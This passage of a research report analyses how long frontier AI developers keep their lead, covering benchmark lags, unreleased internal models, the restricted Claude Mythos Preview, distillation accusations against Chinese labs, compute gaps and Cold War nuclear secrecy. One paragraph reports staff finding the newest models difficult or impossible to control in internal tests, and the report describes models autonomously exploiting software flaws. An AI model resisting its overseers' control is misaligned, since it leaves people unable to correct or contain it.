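| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, largely on coding and agent tasks | 2.2 months | Covers skills on which open-weight developers concentrate |
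| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight and closed models, averaged over days from January to May | 4 months | Counts models as equal unless one is significantly worse; 6 months under a stricter rule |
| WeirdML team, public tests | Time for open-weight models to reach closed models' scores | 4–6 months | Developers can train on the questions |
| WeirdML team, private tests | The same, with unpublished questions | 8–10 months | Less familiar tasks; closed developers may have seen some questions |
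| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five domains | About 8 months | Half the weight falls on the three tests with the widest gaps |
| CAISI, July, overall | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months | Score table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2 |
| CAISI, July, cyber | GLM-5.2 and American models on cyber tests | About 4 months | The matching model predates the jumps of April 2026 |
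| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier closed models | 4–7 months | Shorter on single tasks, longer on simulated network attacks |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Length of task that open and closed models can complete | 5.7 months | Task length depends heavily on the token budget |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months | Most of the tests are about building attacks, where closed models had improved sharply |

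## How long developers hold results before release

Every lag so far is measured between public dates, but developers usually have a model for weeks or months before releasing it. This hidden period is the part of the commercial record that most resembles a state project, which would announce nothing. Outsiders know the internal dates in only a few cases.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Announcement | General release |
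|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
| o1 | November 2023, reports of the Q* project | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 (as o1-preview) |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Not public | July 2025 | Not for months afterwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, early version in use by staff | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (a successor, Claude Fable 5) |
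| Models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 | Not public | Autumn 2026 | Unreleased on November 24, 2026 |

### GPT-4 and o1 from their internal dates

According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, or about August 8, 2022. OpenAI then spent about six months fine-tuning it into the product that people used in March 2023, but the model had most of its ability before fine-tuning. In OpenAI's technical report, the raw model averaged 73.7% across a set of exams, and the fine-tuned model averaged 74.0%.

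For o1, Shlegeris counts ten months from the Q* project, which existed by November 2023. OpenAI was therefore working on the method by then, but nobody outside the company knows whether it had anything as good as o1. The table adds these periods before release to the lags measured from release.

| Rival model | Model it matched | Months from public release | Months from internal date |
|---|---|---|---|
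| Google's Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | 9 | 16 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 12 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | GPT-4 | 14 | 21 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | 16 | 23 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | o1-preview | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 4 | 14 |

The change is much larger for o1, whose lag more than triples. If the method first worked in about November 2023, OpenAI had it for ten months before announcing it. After that, rivals needed between two weeks (if the rumour about Anthropic is right) and ten weeks (for DeepSeek's preview) to get their own versions working. This gives a rough secret lifetime of ten to twelve months, nearly all of it before the announcement. It could be longer, since the method may have worked before anyone reported on Q*, or shorter, if Q* was still only a promising idea in 2023.

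Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training. If so, the method stayed secret for months even though OpenAI didn't think it was a secret.

### Rivals hold models back too

The longer lags in the table overstate OpenAI's lead because they include OpenAI's hidden period and leave out its rivals'. Claude 3 Opus, too, existed before Anthropic released it. The time between the two developers' internal dates is

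*internal lead = forward lag + leader's hidden period − rival's hidden period*

A rival's delay in releasing its results can make a developer's lead look much longer than it was. DeepMind announced Gopher 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. OpenAI had held back its paper for about four months, so the apparent lead was about 22 months. But DeepMind had finished Gopher about a year before announcing it, so the lead between the two models inside the labs was only about 10 months.

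Anthropic has not said when it finished training Claude 3 Opus. If it then took as long to release Opus as OpenAI took to release GPT-4, OpenAI's lead was 12 months, the same as the gap between the two releases. If it took 114 days, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate for a later Anthropic model, the lead was about 15 months. They assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026 and count the days to the release of Fable 5.

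The hidden periods may largely cancel out between American companies, but perhaps not between American and Chinese ones. scaling01 thinks American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones do, which could add another month to the real gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new, and by their figures the delay has roughly halved since GPT-4. They also count an average of 51 days between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic since late 2025, compared with 213 in the GPT-4 era. Frequent releases make it harder to hold back a finished model, but they don't prove that hidden periods are short, because a company can prepare several models at once.

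### Results that developers announce without releasing the model

In some recent cases, developers have announced a result almost at once but withheld the model. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, a result it had kept secret for days at most. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted in late August that OpenAI had since launched GPT-5 but would not release the olympiad model for months. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal score two days after OpenAI, so at least two developers had such a model.

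Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep more models for internal use as the models get better at research. A company that sells access to an automated researcher gives its competitors the same help. Google already had a coding assistant trained on its private data that only its employees could use.

Mathematical results in autumn 2026 showed more clearly how good the internal models had become. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies'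 internal debates.

This is hard to convert into a lead in months. OpenAI published its solutions on October 6 and had not released the model seven weeks later, but nobody outside the company knows when the model finished training. A proof is also a poor substitute for a benchmark score, because the companies may have spent far more computing power on these problems than a customer could afford. That could explain part of the difference between internal and public models. But proving the Riemann hypothesis is such a large step that extra computing power seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

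Anthropic and OpenAI might also be level with each other. Mills's sources describe the same situation at both, so each could be far ahead of every public model without being ahead of its main competitor. A Chinese developer that releases its best model quickly would look closer to them than it is. scaling01 suspected this in July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up. scaling01 thought Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities. scaling01 also presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, had already finished training.

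The people Mills interviewed said safety was the main reason for the delays. Researchers had found the newest models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies stopped releasing their best models, comparisons between public models would no longer measure the frontier.

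### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer restricting access to a frontier model. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that staff began using an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it would not damage the company's systems.

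The hidden period was therefore 42 days, counted from first internal use. Counting from the end of training is harder because, as scaling01 points out, the February version may not have been the one Anthropic described in April. Another 63 days passed before the general public could use a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable and Mythos models released as a pair are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair. Fable's safeguards prevent it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

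Anthropic also kept at least part of its method secret. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, and as saying it can't offer public proof because the details are "research-sensitive". The secret part of the method probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Mythos Preview is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3.

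OpenAI reached a similar level in cybersecurity within weeks. Twenty-three days after Anthropic's announcement, on April 30, UK AISI published tests that found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (Willison, 2026) noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter security puzzles.

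Ten attempts are too few to rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had also matched an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then improved. A newer version became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks. The two models were probably close outside cybersecurity as well. scaling01 converted Anthropic's internal scores to estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. GPT-5.5 scores about 158.

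Three weeks is too short to train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement and must have been developing these abilities at the same time as Anthropic. If Anthropic's jump in cyber skill came from an undisclosed method, OpenAI had found it or an equally good one before April 7, and the secret's lifetime had already ended with respect to OpenAI. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could not have prevented that.

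### Whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

Chinese developers took longer, and in late October 2026, more than six months after Mythos Preview's announcement, it was still reasonable to say that none had matched it. In July's UK AISI / CAISI test of models' ability to build attacks, Kimi K3 had scored less than half the average of the leading American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer in August, but no test had shown that it matched Mythos Preview.

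Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, 199 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published the weights on November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for the model, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

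The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had 53, and only Opus 5.5, with 58, ranked higher. Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5, whose ECI score is about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. So on this index a Chinese model had probably passed Mythos Preview's level after about six and a half months, or eight counting from Anthropic's first internal use.

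That conclusion depends on a chain of comparisons, because few outsiders could test Mythos Preview directly. The Intelligence Index also heavily weights coding and agent tasks, where Chinese developers do best. On the broader ECI, scaling01's July forecast predicted that Moonshot would catch up between early November 2026 and late February 2027. K3.1 Pro would need to score almost four points higher than Kimi K3 to match the estimate for Mythos Preview.

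Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity, and it is less clear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it there. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the model's strengths. But Kimi K3 was so far behind in July that K3.1 Pro could be much better and still be weaker than Mythos Preview. By December 2026, a Chinese developer had probably matched Mythos Preview in everyday coding and agent work, but a match in cyberattacks remained unproven.

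The leading closed models had since moved further ahead. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind them on the Intelligence Index on December 4. The gap had been three points in October. Part of the increase may come from a change in Artificial Analysis's tests, since K3.1 Pro's own score had dropped from 55 to about 46 or 47.

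The Mythos Preview case can't show how long restricted access alone would have delayed rivals. Anyone could use Fable 5 for the last 136 days before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot could have learned from its answers. Anthropic had also published a long account of what Mythos Preview could do, so other developers knew those capabilities were achievable. A state project could keep both the model and its existence secret.

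### What inside access is worth

In May 2026 Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders don't. He compared a job at a frontier AI company, including access to its private information, with a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn some months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead. The company employees he asked gave a similar answer on average.

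Of the three kinds of information he values, the most important to him is how companies train models to behave safely and what they do when something goes wrong. Insiders know much more about this than outsiders. The second is early knowledge of what new models can do. He thinks insiders' advantage here has shrunk because competition makes companies release models soon after testing them. Even with Mythos Preview, outsiders could read Anthropic's test results little more than a month after staff began using it. He doubted that OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months.

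New algorithms and network designs come last. Shlegeris thinks companies have little secret know-how, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He also thinks most such secrets would matter little for safety. For example, an undisclosed trick that halved the cost of training might be worth billions of dollars to a competitor but add almost nothing to his estimate.

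The 2.5-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an algorithmic secret lasts. It is Shlegeris's own estimate of the value of a whole body of information, and he says he is not very sure of it. He is also unusually well connected, since he often talks to researchers at the leading companies and some of them occasionally tell him what seem to be important commercial secrets. An outsider without these contacts would gain more from a job inside. But a new employee would learn mainly about one company, and not everything about it. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's access closes more than half of the gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

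A single figure also leaves out the exceptions, which matter most for a policy of secrecy. Besides o1 and the Chinchilla rule, Shlegeris mentions a negative finding. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not bring massive gains. Such a finding may be easier to keep secret than a successful method, because it yields no product for rivals to examine, but it could still save a competitor months of work.

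Shlegeris expected insiders' advantage to shrink at first and then perhaps to grow a lot. If one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled clearly ahead, it would feel less pressure to release its models, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders. By November, Mills reported a wide gap between internal and public models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This gap had a different cause, which was that the companies were struggling to make the models safe enough to release. But the effect on outsiders is the same, and an estimate made that month would probably have been higher than 2.5.

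## How rivals catch up, and which routes secrecy would close

Rivals catch up with a leading developer mainly by finding the same methods themselves, reading published research, hiring its staff, picking up information in conversation, training on its models' outputs or stealing its files. A state project that published nothing and sold nothing would close some of these routes and barely affect others, so the value of its secrecy depends on which routes rivals use most.

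### Rediscovery and published research

Secrecy is least effective against rivals who discover the same methods independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the cyber skills of Mythos Preview 23 days after Anthropic announced that model, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. A state project that announced nothing would keep rivals from hearing that a method works, which is news that helped them match o1, but it couldn't stop them from having the same idea.

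Some statistical evidence suggests that developers improve without copying whoever is ahead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with their own previous models and with the best rival models, one capability at a time. Developers improved most where their previous model was weak. After adjusting for that, the analysis found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a stronger new model. If developers improved mainly by copying, a rival's lead in coding, for example, should make it easier for them to improve at coding. But the data can't show why developers improved, and stronger rivals may have had an effect too small to detect.

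Published research helps all developers substantially. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by a factor of 7.5 in under two years. That figure includes ideas that spread by other routes, so it is an upper estimate for the effect of publication alone.

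A state project could withhold its own papers, but the leading American companies already publish little about their best models, so this would change less than it would have in 2020. Rivals and the project would both still read everyone else's papers.

### Staff, conversation and theft

The evidence on staff moves is mostly anecdotal. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can leave one company for a competitor. Epoch AI notes that people move from richer developers to poorer ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and from poorer to richer. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch thinks this partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American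 institutions stay there. Departing staff therefore probably take secrets to other American companies sooner than to Chinese ones.

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from each other's research, whatever route it travels by. In one estimate that Epoch cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raises a company's market value by 2–3%. This can't be converted into months of catch-up time, but Epoch doubts that an effect this size could make up for a large shortage of compute.

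A state project could close much of this route with security clearances and criminal penalties for disclosure. But it would have to recruit from the companies, and the recruits' former colleagues would still know what they had worked on together. Someone who left the project could also steer a new employer away from dead ends without revealing a document or formula.

Conversation may be the fastest way for methods to spread between neighbouring companies. The closest we have to a measurement of its speed is a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working two weeks after o1 was announced, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had heard anything beforehand. Security clearances would keep most technical detail out of casual talk. The project's existence, its hires and the number of chips it bought would be harder to hide, and a rumour of success might be enough to make rivals start looking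 for the method.

Theft is the hardest route to measure, because a victim may never notice it or may keep quiet. In one known case, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A state project could guard its files better than a company does, perhaps at the higher security levels RAND has defined. But it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals who could no longer hire its staff or use its models would have more reason to steal from it.

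### The tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly this position. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Whichever they choose has to help them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides become twice as efficient.

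Developers short of compute have a strong incentive to save it. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO, the training algorithm behind R1, and a form of attention that needs less memory. Leading developers may also be more cautious, because a failed experiment in a very large training run wastes more compute. But developers use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more of it can test more ideas. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch therefore expects the leaders to innovate at least as fast as rivals with less compute.

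Epoch also doubts that copying methods can close the gap. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn what works from others. The leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods.

Mertens and colleagues split each model's score into the effects of training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer and the individual model. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Across all the models, the developer explained 14–18% of the differences in scores. They call this developer effect "secret sauce", but it includes good data and distillation from other models as well as secret methods. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and the date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently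 as those at the 10th, so much of what looks like a company's secret advantage may be specific to a single model.

The study probably understates the value of a method like o1's. It calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which leaves out reinforcement learning. Its data also end two months after R1. Its frontier starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-4, which used far more compute, so the growth in frontier compute looks larger than it was.

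A rough calculation suggests that a tenfold compute gap could explain most of the lag by itself. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose at a rate of about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. In early 2026, the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was also 8 points. The match is partly luck, since the tenfold figure covers all of a company's compute and the Llama figures cover single training runs. But if the calculation is roughly right, the followers' methods, combined with their gains from distillation, are about as good as the leaders' methods. The calculation doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

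### What distillation can transfer

Epoch considers distillation the most promising of the three ways to offset the gap. Its main evidence comes from Qwen models of four sizes that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Parameters active on each word | AIME 2024, contest mathematics | MATH, competition problems | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
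| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model is almost as large as R1 by this measure, so it provides little evidence about savings. The 7B model, about a fifth of R1's size, stayed much closer to R1 on MATH than on the other two tests. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. This difference suggests that a developer can copy a narrow skill with little compute but needs much more for general ability.

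Two broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving in compute. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size after training on a sixth as much text. Their developers used other techniques besides distillation, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

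A student model learns more when its training data includes more of the teacher model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with a small Llama model that scored below 1% on grade-school mathematics. Training on questions and correct answers raised its score to 3%. Training on worked reasoning from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to 52–55%. Some of that gain probably came from learning to set out an answer properly. On the harder MATH problems, the score was 11% with answers alone and 12–16% with the reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

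Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, therefore weakens distillation without stopping it. A state project that gave outsiders no access would stop distillation of its own models, but rivals could still learn from any commercial models that remained on sale.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the number of exchanges for each developer. The table converts these counts into tokens, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

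| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agent tasks, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Agentic coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced the activity using technical data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still preparing a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued learning from the newest model. Anthropic concludes that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion and uses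 it to argue for export controls on chips.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert disputed the importance of the figures. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax were large enough to improve the later stages of training. He still didn't consider distillation crucial. In reinforcement learning, a model has to practise on its own attempts, which another company's model can't supply. But the volume of exchanges doesn't by itself show how much they helped. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, which is about the top of the range for its exchanges with Claude.

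The US government made a broader accusation on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

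China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Chinese embassy had already called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Some American companies also objected to Washington's treatment of distillation. In a July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others defended it as an essential method and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

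The agencies' dates fit poorly with some of their claims. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough, but neither was a reasoning model, and o1 isn't on the list. The list therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek used outputs from American models, but not the claim that it learned o1's method from them.

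The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar problem. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the White House said the same in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argued in August that this left too little time for Fable 5 to have had much effect. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of training, but it must have built most of Kimi K3's ability before then.

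Distillation could still have mattered a great deal. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that these companies would hardly put so much effort into something that didn't help. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because a company would also do it for a modest saving. CNAS acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the benefit. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

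### Efficient engineering as an alternative explanation

Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of their chips. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that they had made attention, one of the most compute-intensive parts of a language model, about ten times simpler to compute. He thinks restrictions on buying Nvidia's best chips pushed them to look for efficiencies that American companies didn't need. Another firm, Larridin, found that Chinese models handled about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the price of American models. These claims are mainly about efficiency and price, so they explain how a developer with few chips can train and serve a good model, but not where the model's hardest skills came from.

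*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems a program can check. Reinforcement learning needs varied problems, reliable checking and good engineering, which each developer has to build for itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had shown that a model can even begin this training without worked examples of reasoning. Zyphra distils other companies' models, so the researcher knows the technique first-hand but also has a reason to defend it.

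Others think this gives the engineers too much credit. Just Security, citing the disclosures by American companies, argued it was now clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how much of the gains would remain without distillation.

Sources disagree about whether Chinese developers could replace the data they now take from American models. CNAS notes that China's industry for paying experts to write training material is relatively undeveloped, and thinks Chinese developers may depend on distillation instead. The Zyphra researcher replies that American companies pay human experts for similar material, that China has plenty of experts, and that distillation is simply cheaper. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* also expects China's expert-data industry to develop if developers need it. It predicts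 that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones such as ByteDance, which have a lot of their own data.

### What withholding a model would add to a lead

If rivals rely heavily on a leader's outputs, today's lags understate how long they would take to match a withheld method, because without those outputs they would have to work out for themselves how the leader had produced each skill. If rivals mostly rediscover methods themselves, a leader that withheld its model would lose its customers and gain little time.

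Suppose Epoch's "several-fold" estimate means that distillation makes a follower's compute go three to five times as far. At the rate at which Llama 3.1's scores rose with compute, that is worth roughly 4 to 6 ECI points, or three to five months of frontier progress. Without distillation, open-weight models would lag by seven to eleven months on Epoch's index, rather than four to six. These figures describe the effect on a rival's scores, and the effect on the lifetime of a particular method could be much larger or close to nothing.

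A formal model gives a larger effect under its own assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies what would happen if the leading country paused its AI development and a follower did not. The follower advances according to

*progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)*

where the second term stands for knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 0.11, so this spread closes 11% of the remaining gap each month. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its progress from the leader at first and needs 12 months to catch up. With δ set to zero and everything else unchanged, the same equations give about 20 months. However, Gan chose δ to fit an assumed lag and catch-up time, so the 81% is not a measurement. Rivals that relied less on the leader would lose less time.

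The known cases suggest that how much secrecy would slow rivals depends on the kind of advance. Rivals found o1's basic method without seeing its full reasoning, and academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 without any access to it. Distillation probably matters more for the many coding and agent skills that developers have added since, because each skill needs its own training problems. Withholding its models might therefore give a state project several more months of lead in breadth of ability, but protect a single powerful idea much less once rivals suspected that it worked.

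A shortage of compute can keep a rival behind even after it knows the method. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The United States has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Lawfare mentions a Chinese blogger's report that DeepSeek V4 handles only text because the company was short of computing power and cash. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. A lead in compute would survive a leak, so a state project with far more chips than its rivals could stay ahead for years without keeping any method secret for long.

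### China's draft export controls

Knowledge also flows from Chinese developers to American ones. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had published the model's weights, so this was legal.

China may now restrict some of this flow. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover large models trained on the most sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

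The draft would not affect most of the current exchange. Yuyuan Tantian's *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?*, an explanation from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, says foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services. Open-source releases would get a licence almost automatically, and methods already public would be exempt. The draft also contains numerical criteria, such as more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by late October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

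As drafted, the rules would slow private transfers of technology more than they would slow the spread of published weights and papers. But Beijing could later use them to refuse a release. Such a refusal would hurt a secret American project more than the current draft would, because the project would still depend on outside research for ideas its own staff had not found.

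## How long governments kept nuclear and cryptographic methods to themselves

The lags discussed so far all come from companies that sell access to their models or publish the weights. Governments have kept some technical methods secret without selling anything based on them, and for a few nuclear and cryptographic methods, historians can now date both the original discovery and the rival one. Rivals have matched most AI landmarks within months, but these methods stayed exclusive for about three to sixteen years, though secrecy was not always the reason for the delay.

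### The atomic bomb: a stolen design and a shortage of uranium

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on August 29, 1949. Secrecy explains little of this lag, because Soviet spies had passed on much of the design before the American test. In April 1945 Moscow praised information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which included how explosives would set off the bomb. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet bomb as a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Two other spies, Ted Hall and David Greenglass, also helped. A fourth, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), so a government may not know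 for decades how widely its secret has leaked.

Soviet physicists could probably have designed a bomb themselves. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told The Independent that they had begun their own version but built the American one first because it was known to work. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium explosive. The historian David Holloway says they started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain (interview, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the 1940 memorandum that started Britain's bomb research.

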